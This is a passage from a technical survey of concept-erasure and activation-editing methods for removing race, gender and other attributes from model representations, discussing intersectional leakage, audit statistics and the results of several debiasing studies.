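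INLP had little effect. On CelebA it changed the two rates to 0.09 and 0.34, and on questionnaire answers about anxiety it left the best-off group at 0.27 and moved the worst-off group from 0.50 to 0.49. These changes are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The gaps that Subramanian and colleagues measured could also hide levelling down, because a gap shows only how far a group is from the overall rate.

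### Gender, race and age in medical data

The newest test comes from Mogharabin and colleagues, who found that applying LEACE to hospital records widened the gap between intersectional groups. Their own eraser, KINDER, first passes each vector through a large set of random cosine functions, which turns many nonlinear differences between groups into differences between the groups' averages. It then deletes directions in which those averages differ. The groups can be defined by combinations of attributes.

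The table shows the intersectional gap, in percentage points, for several tasks. The gap is the average of four differences between the best and worst results for any combination of attributes. The first three are the differences in the share of positive predictions, the true positive rate and the accuracy. The fourth is the difference in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate, whichever is larger.

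| Task and model | No edit | LEACE | KINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital, attributes erased one at a time (ResNet) | 47 | 73 | 46 |
| Deaths in hospital, main experiment (TabM) | 46.6 | 54.4 | 46.6 |
| Deaths in hospital, average of three runs (TabM) | 70.8 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| Smiling in photographs (I-JEPA) | 11.5 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Glaucoma in eye images and notes (FactorCL) | 95.8 | 84.8 | 83.7 |
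| Glaucoma in eye images and notes (CLIP) | 80.7 | 87.1 | 79.1 |

The second and third rows come from the same data and the same type of model, but LEACE widened the gap by 8 points in the main experiment and narrowed it by 26 points in the average of three runs.

Very small groups are a likely reason. The hospital data contain 72,114 records with labels for gender, race and age. When the records are grouped by these attributes and the outcome, the largest group has 24,464 times as many members as the smallest, which consists of Native American women aged 50 or younger who died. The smallest group therefore has at most two members, so the model's true positive rate for it can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. One changed prediction can move the whole score by many points. The worst-off group's accuracy before the edit was exactly 50 percent in all three runs, which also suggests that it has very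 few patients.

The improvement in the three-run average may come from a change of classifier rather than from erasure. To test LEACE, Mogharabin and colleagues replaced the model's final classifier with a linear one. Five of the six existing and new erasers they tested this way had gaps between 45 and 50 points, although the methods differ a lot. The version of KINDER that kept the original type of classifier had a gap of 72 points, about the same as no edit. The linear classifiers were also much less accurate. Accuracy fell from 92 percent to about 78 percent with LEACE, while always predicting survival would be right about 90 percent of the time. Testing the linear classifier on unedited vectors would show how much of the change is due to the classifier.

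Results were more encouraging on a task in which models outline parts of the eye. For the worst-off combination of race, gender and ethnicity, the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one rose from 65.9 percent to 69.2 percent with LEACE and 70.2 percent with KINDER, averaged over several runs. But the LEACE and KINDER results varied by more than 5 points between runs, so the improvement is uncertain.

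### Erasing a list of scores at once

KRaM, the nonlinear eraser from Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, can take a list of scores as its label. They tested this on GPT-3.5 representations of online comments, erasing religion and gender in separate runs. The gender run still comes close to a joint test of gender and sexual orientation, because its eight scores include "heterosexual" and "bisexual" as well as "male", "female" and "transgender".

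KRaM learns to move apart comments that have similar lists of scores. Two comments that both score high on "female" and "bisexual" count as more alike than two that share only one of these scores, so the method can respond to combinations as well as single categories. Accuracy on the main task, recognising toxic comments, fell only slightly, from 91.9 to 90.1 percent in the gender run and from 93.2 to 92.1 percent in the religion run. For some religions, a neural probe trying to recover the score had an error up to 76 percent higher than with the best competing eraser.

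However, the probes predicted each score separately, so we can't tell from this experiment whether combinations of scores can still be recovered. Researchers have rarely checked this directly, but they did in the 2022 tests of FaRM and found that intersectional groups did not leak.

### Combining two edits with AND and OR

Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, tried to reach combinations without labelling them. A conceptor is a matrix that describes how strongly a set of word vectors extends in each direction. If the mean square of the vectors along some axis is s, the conceptor's value there is, with the default setting,

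c = s / (s + 1),

and the edit multiplies every vector's coordinate on that axis by 1 − c. It therefore shrinks strong directions more than weak ones.

Two conceptors, for example one from gender words and one from race words, can be joined by the logical operations AND and OR. When they share the same axes, the formulas for values c and d on one axis are

c AND d = 1 / (1/c + 1/d − 1),

c OR d = 1 − 1 / (1/(1 − c) + 1/(1 − d) − 1).

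Suppose the gender conceptor has the value 0.8 on the first axis and 0.2 on the second, and the race conceptor has 0.2 and 0.8. AND gives 0.19 on both axes, so the edit keeps 81 percent of each coordinate. OR gives 0.81, so the edit keeps only 19 percent. Applying the gender and race edits one after the other would keep 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent, almost the same as with OR.

Yifei and colleagues report that the method reduces intersectional bias efficiently. They specify AND for this purpose in their algorithm but OR in their description of it, and the two operations have very different effects in this example. Neither operation is designed to find an interaction. If the gender words and the race words both have a mean square of 0 on some axis, both conceptors are 0 there, and so are their AND and OR, so information specific to Black women on that axis would remain after the edit. The method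 would need words or sentences about Black women in particular to detect it.

### Side effects on other attributes

Editing one attribute can also make a model more biased on another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each of the 160 edits targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and they tested every edited model on all four attributes.

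Two of the methods are simple forms of concept erasure. They compute a direction from contrasting phrases, such as "He is" and "She is" or "Black person" and "White person", and remove it from the model's internal vectors, either in one layer or in the last five. The third method, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

The test, StereoSet, gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" with three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence. A coherence score L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers one of the first two to the unrelated sentence. A stereotype score S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The overall score is

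L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If an edit lowers S to 55 and L to 75, the overall score falls to 67.5, even though the model has a weaker preference for stereotypes.

The edits significantly improved the overall score for the targeted attribute in 20.6 percent of cases. They significantly worsened the score for untargeted attributes in 31.5 percent of cases. Edits aimed at race lowered the race score by 1.70 points on average and the profession score by 3.20. The overall score combines bias and coherence, so part of this harm is a loss of coherence rather than an increase in bias.

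The erasure methods often failed even at their main purpose, which was to lower the stereotype score for the target. Deleting the direction in one layer lowered that score in 35 percent of runs, and deleting it in five layers lowered it in 42.5 percent. An edit with random effects could do about as well. BiasEdit succeeded in 72.5 percent of runs, but its effects varied the most between models.

Chand and colleagues attribute the side effects to overlap between the model's representations of gender, race, religion and profession. Religion was especially sensitive to edits aimed at other attributes. But StereoSet has only 78 test items for religion, compared with 976 for race, so one changed answer moves the stereotype score for religion by 1.3 points. Critics have also found errors in StereoSet and question whether all its stereotypes are harmful.

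Chand and colleagues edited one attribute at a time and did not test combinations such as Black women. They suggest editing the attributes one after another in future work, starting with those that depend least on the others.

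## How large are the differences that separate erasure leaves behind?

After separate erasure, the average representations of subgroups can differ only through interactions between attributes, so erasing gender and race one at a time may be good enough if interactions are rare or small. Very few studies have measured these interactions in edited representations. The closest evidence comes from language models' answers about fictitious people and from image models. One audit of language models found interactions in 3 percent of subgroups. In image models, an erased attribute could often still be detected among people who shared another label.

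### Why "worse than either attribute alone" is a poor test

Many audits report intersectional bias when a model's treatment of a subgroup is further from a reference point than its treatment of either attribute alone. Effects that simply add together usually meet this condition. In the earlier example from Rahul and colleagues, 3 points of anxiety and 4 of depression put a Muslim woman 5 points from the reference, even though the two attributes do not interact.

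For any two effects u and v that simply add up, the squared distance is

|u + v|² = |u|² + |v|² + 2 u·v.

If u and v are equally long, their sum is longer than either of them whenever the angle between them is less than 120 degrees, so a combined shift can exceed both single shifts without any interaction. Requiring it to exceed both also misses real interactions. Suppose being a woman adds 3 points of anxiety and being Muslim removes 4. The sum is −1, and an interaction of −1.5 would move a Muslim woman to −2.5, which is still a smaller shift than the 4 points for being Muslim alone. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts how often a model's answer changes when a second attribute appears in a test item, but this count doesn't separate additive effects from interactions either.

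### Distance from the additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues instead measure how far a subgroup's average answers are from the prediction of the additive regression described earlier. The Muslim woman in the first example scores 0.

In a finite sample the distance is never exactly 0, so the researchers also estimate how large it can get by chance. They keep the part of each person's answers that the regression predicts and randomly flip the sign of the rest. An interaction shifts all members of a subgroup in the same direction, so the random flips cancel it but keep the separate effects of the attributes. They repeat this 2,000 times and record the largest distance in each round, adjusted for group size. A subgroup counts as interacting only if its adjusted distance exceeds 95 percent of these maximums.

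The usual test shuffles the identity labels among people. This removes the separate effects along with any interaction, so even an ordinary effect of gender looks unusual compared with the shuffled data. On 150 synthetic datasets without interactions, each with 738 subgroups, the usual criterion produced 66.1 false positives per dataset and the new one 0.09. The researchers then added interactions of known size. The new method found 84 percent of them, while the usual criterion found 32 percent, even when it used sign-flipping instead of shuffling.

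The new method is less reliable when answers are whole numbers, as on a questionnaire. With such answers, it raised at least one false alarm in 20 percent of datasets, or 40 percent counting the interactions that rounding creates. The published alternatives did so in at least 73 percent.

### Interactions in the answers of 13 open models

The audit used 10,000 fictitious Indians, each described by gender identity, age, sexual orientation, wealth, religion and caste. Language models rated every person on 82 questionnaire items. Across the 13 open models, an average of 22 of the 738 subgroups (3.0 percent) showed an interaction on nine summary scores, such as extraversion and anxiety. On the separate items, the average was 55 (7.5 percent). The usual criterion flagged 52 subgroups on the summary scores, but only about nine of these were among the 22.

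Gender identity crossed with sexual orientation showed the largest differences of any pairing in every model. Its 12 subgroups make up a third of all subgroups flagged on the summary scores. All 13 models rated queer transgender people as more extraverted than expected from the two labels separately, and ten rated them as less anxious. The shifts are small, with a typical model lowering the anxiety score by 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21.

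The researchers also wrote four versions of the same person that differed only in two labels. Changing "man" to "transgender person" and "heterosexual" to "queer" produced an interaction in all 13 models, about five times as large as in a control pairing of age and wealth. When "woman" replaced "transgender person", the interaction was clearly larger than the control in only five models. In this audit, an additive description fits binary gender better than a scheme with a third value. If the models' vectors follow the same pattern, separate erasure is more likely to fail when gender has a third value.

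The 3.0 percent could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it includes only interactions that the test could detect, and many caste subgroups were small. When the researchers changed only caste and class, from a rich Brahmin to a poor working-class Dalit, they found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models. It could be too high because one strong interaction distorts the predictions for related subgroups, so some of the 22 were probably flagged only because of others. Only about half of the flagged subgroups were flagged again in a fresh sample half the size of the first. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the drop in anxiety for queer transgender people weakened or disappeared in most models.

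These results concern what models attribute to people in a description. The audit involved no erasure, and a model's answers may be additive even when its vectors are not, or vice versa. The attributes also did not include race categories such as Black and white.

### Simulated survey respondents

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found a much larger departure from addition in simulated survey answers. They asked eight models to answer questions from 15 US opinion surveys as members of subgroups such as Black Republicans, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. The real subgroups' opinions were close to the sum of the attributes' separate effects, but the models' answers mostly reflected one attribute and neglected the other. In 75 to 82 percent of comparisons, a model's error for a pair of attributes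 looked more like its error for one of them than like the sum of both errors. For GPT-4o-mini the share was 78 percent, compared with about 40 percent expected by chance if its answers were perfectly additive and 84 percent if it always dropped an attribute.

This is consistent with the low figure from the Indian audit, because the two studies estimate the separate effects from different data. Rennard and Xypolopoulos use prompts that mention only one attribute, while Rahul and colleagues use people who all have six attributes. Suppose a model shifts an answer by 3 for "woman" alone and by 4 for "Muslim" alone, but gender has no effect when a prompt also mentions religion. The shift for a Muslim woman is then 4, not the 7 predicted by adding the two effects. But across the four combinations of gender and religion, the shift is 4 for Muslims and 0 for Hindus regardless of gender, so the effects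 are perfectly additive.

Fitting an eraser on texts that mention both attributes would reveal no interaction here. An interaction would appear if the neglected attribute varied between combinations, as the survey study suggests it does. GPT-4o-mini neglected labels such as "Black" and "Hispanic" too often, and "White" too rarely, relative to how much race matters in real answers.

### Two cues in a model's internal vectors

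Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how two attributes combine inside a model. They wrote conversations with hints about a user's race, gender or age, such as foods and hobbies, and had five models recommend films. They subtracted the internal vector for a matching neutral conversation from the vector for each conversation with hints. When a conversation hinted at two attributes, they tried to rebuild this difference from the differences for each attribute alone.

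With the best weights for each conversation, a weighted sum of the separate differences left a remainder that was on average about 35 percent as long as the whole difference. For race and gender in Llama-3-8B, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, where exact addition would give 1 for both. But most of this remainder may have nothing to do with race or gender as such. Separate differences taken from another conversation with the same kinds of hints could rebuild almost nothing, so the vectors depend heavily on the particular wording. LEACE uses averages over many texts, in which much of the effect of wording cancels out.

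In the recommendations themselves, only 12 interactions remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In one of them, replacing white with Black cues in Llama-3-8B raised the share of racially stereotyped films by 26 percentage points for users with female cues and by 10 points for those with male cues. The overall shift in film descriptions was 28 to 38 percent smaller than the sum of the separate shifts, but this is weaker evidence because any change of wording alters the recommendations somewhat, and adding two shifts counts that effect twice.

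Yan and colleagues also removed single directions for race, gender or age, which sometimes reduced stereotyped recommendations for one attribute without affecting the other. They did not test whether a probe could still recover either attribute.

### Leakage among people who share another label

He and colleagues did test edited vectors, although they erased only one attribute of each pair. Their theorem applies to their chest X-ray study because the two labels, tubes and diagnosis, are correlated. If an edit prevents linear probes from detecting tubes across all patients, either the vectors lose all linear information about the diagnosis, or a linear probe can still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

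In the X-ray data, about 88 percent of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of the others. Suppose patients with a collapsed lung score 10 on some axis and everyone else scores 0, whether or not they have a tube. Patients with a tube then average 8.8, and those without average 1.1. Subtracting 7.7 from the score of every patient with a tube makes the averages equal, but it also creates a difference between patients with the same diagnosis. Among those with a collapsed lung, patients with a tube now score 2.3, while patients without one still score 10.

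He and colleagues applied an edit of this kind, which subtracts the average difference from each patient's vector. A neural network then became better at detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. Its score rose from 0.877 to 0.944, where 0.5 is chance.

LEACE lowers the scores within a diagnosis, but not to chance. The table gives results for new patients, using vectors from an image model trained on chest X-rays. The "best probe" is the stronger of a linear probe and a small neural network, chosen on separate data.

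| What the probe predicts | No edit | LEACE | Conditional eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, among all patients (best probe) | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis (best probe) | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within a diagnosis (linear probe) | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung (linear probe) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung (neural network) | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

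The LEACE vectors reveal more about who had a tube than the diagnosis alone does, as the within-diagnosis score of 0.771 shows. An ordinary audit would miss this, because the best probe without the diagnosis scored only 0.804, while guessing from the diagnosis alone scored 0.886.

If the probe's outputs follow bell curves with equal spread, the linear scores correspond to a gap of 1.3 standard deviations before the edit and 0.4 after it. Some of the gap remains because the researchers fitted the eraser on other patients.

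They repeated the test on 85 pairs of attributes from the celebrity photographs, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image models. Within groups, the best probes still scored between 0.860 and 0.900 after LEACE, so 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the original leakage remained. Most of that leakage is nonlinear information, which LEACE is not designed to remove. On vectors from CLIP, one of the four models, a linear probe scored 0.579 on average and 0.619 for the most strongly correlated third of pairs, equivalent to gaps of about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations.

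### Erasing within each group

The conditional eraser in the table, which He and colleagues call TC-LEACE, calculates the difference between patients with and without a tube separately for each diagnosis. It then deletes the two resulting directions from all vectors in a single LEACE edit. It requires tube and diagnosis labels for every patient during fitting, but no labels when applied.

On the X-rays, this method avoided about three-quarters of LEACE's damage to the linear detection of collapsed lungs, with almost the same leakage within each diagnosis. However, tubes become easier to detect across the whole patient population, because the vectors still reveal the diagnosis, which is correlated with having a tube. He and colleagues accept this because the recipients are allowed to know the diagnosis. The method also needs enough examples of every combination, which the X-ray data barely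 had.

The conditional eraser's advantage over LEACE depends on how strongly the labels are correlated. For the most correlated third of the face-attribute pairs, the conditional eraser avoided about two-thirds of the main part of LEACE's damage to the other attribute. For the least correlated third, it did slightly more damage than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

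### When both labels are protected

If the two labels are gender and race instead of the tube and the diagnosis, and both should be erased, the theorem no longer implies a leak. It applies only if the vectors keep linear information about the second label. An edit that gives every combination of gender and race the same average vector removes the linear information about both.

The measured leaks also include additive differences that erasing the second attribute would remove. That erasure would be another linear edit, which cannot add information, so the best possible probe could not improve. The scores are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what separate erasure leaves behind for those pairs. They provide little evidence about the size of the leak for gender and race. Some of the face pairs include gender or age, such as gender with black hair, but none combines gender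 with age or race.

Applying the conditional eraser and then erasing race gives a joint erasure. In the earlier example with three axes, Black women and Black men differ by (2, 0, 2), and white women and white men by (2, 0, −2). Erasing gender within each race removes both directions, which together span the first and third coordinates. Erasing race then removes the remaining axis. With two genders and seven races, the first step removes up to seven directions and the second up to six, for a total of up to 13, the same as erasing all 14 combinations at once. The small groups are also just as hard to estimate.

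Sometimes race should stay readable, for instance because doctors need it to check a model for unequal results. In that case, the conditional eraser is enough to hide gender from linear probes among people of the same race. But if gender and race are correlated in the data, a probe could still use race to guess gender more accurately.

### A test to run after any erasure

Since nobody can tell in advance how large the interactions are, developers should test each edited set of vectors on people whose data they did not use to fit the eraser or train the probes. They can start with a separate gender probe for each race and a separate race probe for each gender, because a single linear probe that receives race as an extra input can miss the leak. He et al. recommend including nonlinear probes and reporting every group's score, because an average can hide one group in which the probe does well.

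The next step is to train a probe for the combination itself, such as Black women against everyone else. This probe uses all the data, so it can detect a difference too faint to show in one small group. It also directly measures whether the vectors reveal that someone is a Black woman.

Each result should include an error bar and the number of people it is based on. When a group of n people is compared with a much larger one, the score of a probe that only guesses at random has a standard error of about 1/√(12n). The table gives the range in which such a probe would score 95 percent of the time.

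| People in the smaller group | Scores consistent with chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 34 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Each test set in the X-ray study had 34 patients with a tube but no collapsed lung. To set a threshold for their overall within-group score, He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis, retrained the probes and recorded their scores. They counted a score as a leak only if it was above 0.578 for the X-rays or 0.523 for the much larger face dataset. They calculated error bars by resampling whole patients, since images of the same person are not independent. An audit of many subgroups also needs a stricter threshold, such as the one Rahul and colleagues take from the largest distance in each round.

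Without error bars, small groups can look worse off than they are. In Rennard and Xypolopoulos's data, rare combinations of traits seemed hardest to simulate. The error for Republican atheists was 0.277, but 0.099 of that arose because the surveys included few real Republican atheists. The remaining 0.178 was below the average for common combinations.

Small groups can also look safer than they are. A score of 0.55 from 34 people is not significantly above chance, but the true score could be as high as 0.65, the upper end of the error bar, so the vectors might still reveal that much about the group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends hypothesis tests in place of simple estimates and warns against lowering the standard of fairness just to make estimation possible.

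## Which categories do bias edits to current language models use?

Recent methods for reducing bias inside language models mostly use two genders and two to five races, and they treat race and gender separately. Most try to stop a model from using an attribute in a decision rather than hide the attribute from every probe, but someone still has to list the groups that the model should treat alike.

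### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited language models that screen job applicants. They used an existing set of machine-written texts about decisions such as hiring someone or granting credit, in which the person's race and gender vary. From these texts they found a race direction for each layer of a model:

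1. Average the layer's activations (its internal vectors) over all the texts about Black people, and separately over all the texts about white people.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the race direction u.
3. Calculate the midpoint between the two averages along u.

Repeating the same steps with male and female versions of the texts gives a gender direction. When the model reads a real application, the edit uses the midpoint formula given earlier for men and women to compute one correction for race and one for gender, and subtracts both together from every activation, at every word and in every layer. If the two directions are perpendicular, every activation ends up exactly at the midpoint along each. This technique is called affine concept editing.

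The midpoint matters because activations are not centred on zero. If texts about Black people average 41 along u and texts about white people average 39, setting the component to zero moves both averages by about 40, while setting it to 40 moves them by only 1. In early trials, Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit does not achieve linear guardedness, even on the texts used to compute the directions. Suppose the two racial averages differ by (2, 1) and the coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Dividing the difference by the standard deviations gives (1, 1), and removing the component along that direction from (2, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5). Almost a third of the original distance between the averages remains, so a linear probe could still detect race. LEACE avoids this by undoing the whitening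 after the projection. Karvonen and Marks evaluated their edit by the model's decisions, not with probes.

### Interview rates before and after the edit

The models were given 111 real CVs from IT workers, with only the names and pronouns changed, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. With little context, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They grew to as much as 12 percentage points when the prompt also described the company's culture or asked for only the top 10 percent of candidates. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The direction stayed the same when the passages about diversity were deleted from Meta's description of its culture.

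The models' explanations did not show the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name and pronouns changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The edit requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks applied it to four open models. The gaps fell below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network (Howard or Morehouse for Black candidates, Georgetown or Emory for white ones). The directions came from texts that never used this clue, which is good evidence that they capture more than first names.

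The table shows scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the average interview rate with the realistic prompts, both in percent.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

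Bias correction cannot fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's average interview rate, though Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to it. If two equally large groups are 12 points apart, raising the lower rate to match the higher one lifts the average by only 6 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient towards everybody.

### Candidates outside the two pairs

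Karvonen and Marks state that they covered only Black and white candidates and only men and women. The formula nevertheless changes the activations for every applicant. An invented example shows what can happen to the others. Let a candidate's interview rate be

50 + 5a + 3b − 3c,

where a is the position on the Black–white axis, b the position on the female–male axis, and c a third axis that the edit leaves alone. Black candidates average 1 on the first axis and white candidates −1. Women average 1 on the second and men −1. All four groups average 0 on the third. Asian candidates average −0.5 on the first axis and 2 on the third, and nonbinary candidates average 0 on the second and 1 on the third. The edit sets a and b to 0.

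| Candidates | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 55% | 50% |
| White | 45% | 50% |
| Asian | 41.5% | 44% |
| Women | 53% | 50% |
| Men | 47% | 50% |
| Nonbinary | 47% | 47% |

The edit raises the rate for Asian candidates but widens their gap with white candidates from 3.5 points to 6. Nonbinary candidates start level with men and end up 3 points behind, because the edit raises the men's rate but doesn't change the rate for people already at the midpoint. With other numbers, the edit could narrow these gaps instead. In either case, an audit that compares only Black candidates with white candidates and women with men would show no remaining gap.

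An interaction between race and gender can survive this edit, as it can survive erasing the two separately. Karvonen and Marks report the gaps by race and by gender separately, so fairness gerrymandering would not show up in their results.

Interactions of this kind may be small in hiring. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. The models trained to follow instructions chose women 13 percent more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8 percent more often than white ones. The interaction between race and gender was not significant. But the same models chose disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others, and neither of Karvonen and Marks's directions is designed to correct that.

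A Black–white direction may also miss the divisions that matter in another country. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) compares Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian candidates and reports that Malay and Indian women tended to rank lowest. The paper connects this to theories of intersectional disadvantage, but the effects of ethnicity and gender may be largely additive. In one of its two test formats, the gender gap was similar in all four ethnic groups, with men ranking 0.79 to 1.15 places above women.

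The group a model favours also depends on the task. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 22 gender biases across six models, all favouring women, and 21 racial biases, all favouring the minority group. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries, and every model's average was 1 to 3 percent higher for men. The midpoint edit has an advantage here because it pulls two groups together whichever one the model favours, so nobody has to know which it is.

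### Four races and a change of prompt

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) uses the categories Asian, Black, Latino and white. It tests two small models on decisions about university admissions and job offers, where the applicant's name is the only clue to race.

Nguyen and Tan looked for the part of the activation that changes the model's decision. Their method swaps two applicants' activation coordinates within a candidate subspace (a set of directions) and adjusts the subspace until the swap has the same effect on the decision as exchanging the applicants' names. For Gemma 2B, the best subspace had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and the swap reproduced the effect of a new name in up to 85 percent of cases. LEACE has a different aim, which is to make the groups' average vectors equal, and it would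 need at most three directions to do this for four groups. Because Nguyen and Tan exchanged whole names, their subspace may also contain information about gender or social class.

To reduce bias, they replaced each applicant's coordinates in this subspace with the average over many applicants. This lowered their bias score, which measures how much decisions on the same qualifications vary by race, by 57 percent in admissions and 38 percent in hiring. Deleting the subspace lowered the score further in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject every applicant. Rejecting everyone gives a perfect bias score of 0, so the score is useful only together with the acceptance rates.

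The next table gives Gemma's acceptance rates in percent for three versions of the admissions prompt. All the edits use a subspace learned from the first version.

| Prompt | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running text, before | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| Running text, after averaging | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
| Bulleted list, before | 42.0 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| Bulleted list, after averaging | 1.3 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
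| Race stated outright, before | 68.0 | 57.0 | 70.8 | 18.8 |
| Race stated outright, after averaging | 73.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 | 68.8 |

The edit was useless when the prompt presented the same facts as a list, because Gemma then rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the gaps did shrink, but averaging the entire activation worked about as well, so little of the reduction was specific to the race subspace. Without the edit, Gemma favoured white applicants when it had to infer race from a name but strongly disfavoured them when the prompt stated it, so a category's effect can reverse depending on how the model learns of it.

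The subspace did carry over from admissions to hiring, where it reduced the bias score by 63 percent. Results for the second model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, were weaker throughout. *Breaking Down Bias* describes a similar limit for pruning, which deletes parts of a model. Pruning to reduce racial bias in financial decisions worked poorly in other settings.

Karvonen and Marks had much better results with new prompts than Nguyen and Tan, who learned from one prompt format and edited one layer at the last word. Karvonen and Marks averaged over many scenarios, edited every layer and used models about ten times larger. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these explains the better results.

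### Removing stereotypes but keeping recognition

A model sometimes needs to recognise race or gender, for instance to answer a question about the origin of a name. Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether they could remove stereotypes from Gemma-2-9B without harming this ability. They had the model assign a race or gender to 400 names and to 41 professions. A good edit would leave the answers for names unchanged and make the answers for professions more even.

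They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, most of which are inactive on any given text, and switched off 100 features in each layer. When they chose the features that most influenced the answers for names, racial bias in the answers for professions fell by 34.2 percent and accuracy on names fell by 2.1 percent. Gender bias fell by only 6.1 percent, and accuracy rose slightly.

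Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms. Their figures support a partial separation at best, since two-thirds of the racial bias and nearly all of the gender bias remained. The results also depended on which features were switched off. Switching off only the features that both influenced the answers and correlated with race increased racial bias by over 95 percent in some tests. The method that worked for race increased bias by 75.5 percent for a third attribute, the education level a profession requires.

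The measure of bias depends on the category list because it compares the model's answers with an even split over Black, white, Asian and Hispanic, or over male and female. A model that assigns a quarter of the professions to each of the four races gets a perfect score of 0. If "Middle Eastern" were added to the list, the same answers would score ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22, because none of them name the fifth group.

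### Erasing an attribute and stopping its use

Linear erasure requires any two listed groups i and j to have the same average representation. Stopping a linear decision with weights w from favouring either group on average requires only

w · (E[X | i] − E[X | j]) = 0.

The first condition applies to every coordinate, while the second applies only to a single number. If the decision depends only on the first coordinate, groups at (0, 2) and (0, −2) satisfy the second condition, even though a probe can easily tell them apart.

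Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found a model in roughly this state. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Approval rates were equal, but the distance between the two groups' average activations grew from layer to layer. Adding the racial difference to the activations in a middle layer reversed nearly all decisions of one kind. However, they added it at 5 to 40 times its natural size, so the result is weak evidence about how the model treats ordinary applications. More worryingly, they made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer, so an attribute that a model has stopped using can come back into use after further training.

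One argument against complete erasure is that a model may need to notice race to avoid a stereotype. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that models trained to behave well often fail to represent race early in their processing when the context is ambiguous, and that these models show more racial stereotypes in word association tests.

Stopping a model from using a concept still depends on categories, because both conditions above apply only to listed groups. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) look for neurons that make a model favour one group when it completes sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is". They fix those neurons at a constant value to make the model's probabilities more even across the groups on their list, which for gender are only male and female.

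*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) requires no group labels. It runs a model on test questions, selects those the model gets wrong, and computes the difference between the model's activations for the right and wrong answers. Adding this difference to the activations raised accuracy on bias questions by 10.1 percent on average. The categories come from the test, whose ten sections include gender identity, religion, and race combined with gender, so a group that no question mentions has no influence on the edit.

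Adding a category has become easier. Karvonen and Marks needed no labels for real applicants, only texts with different names and pronouns, and anyone can generate thousands of such texts about nonbinary or Native American candidates. This gets around the shortage of real examples, but it works only if the model can infer the group from the cues. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group suggested by a CV, the models were right at least 98.5 percent of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, 48 percent for Native American ones and 8 percent for white ones. For the white versions, they mostly answered that they could not tell. If a model treats a white CV as giving no information about race, a Black–white midpoint lies halfway between a Black candidate and one whose race is unknown.

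### Edits with more groups

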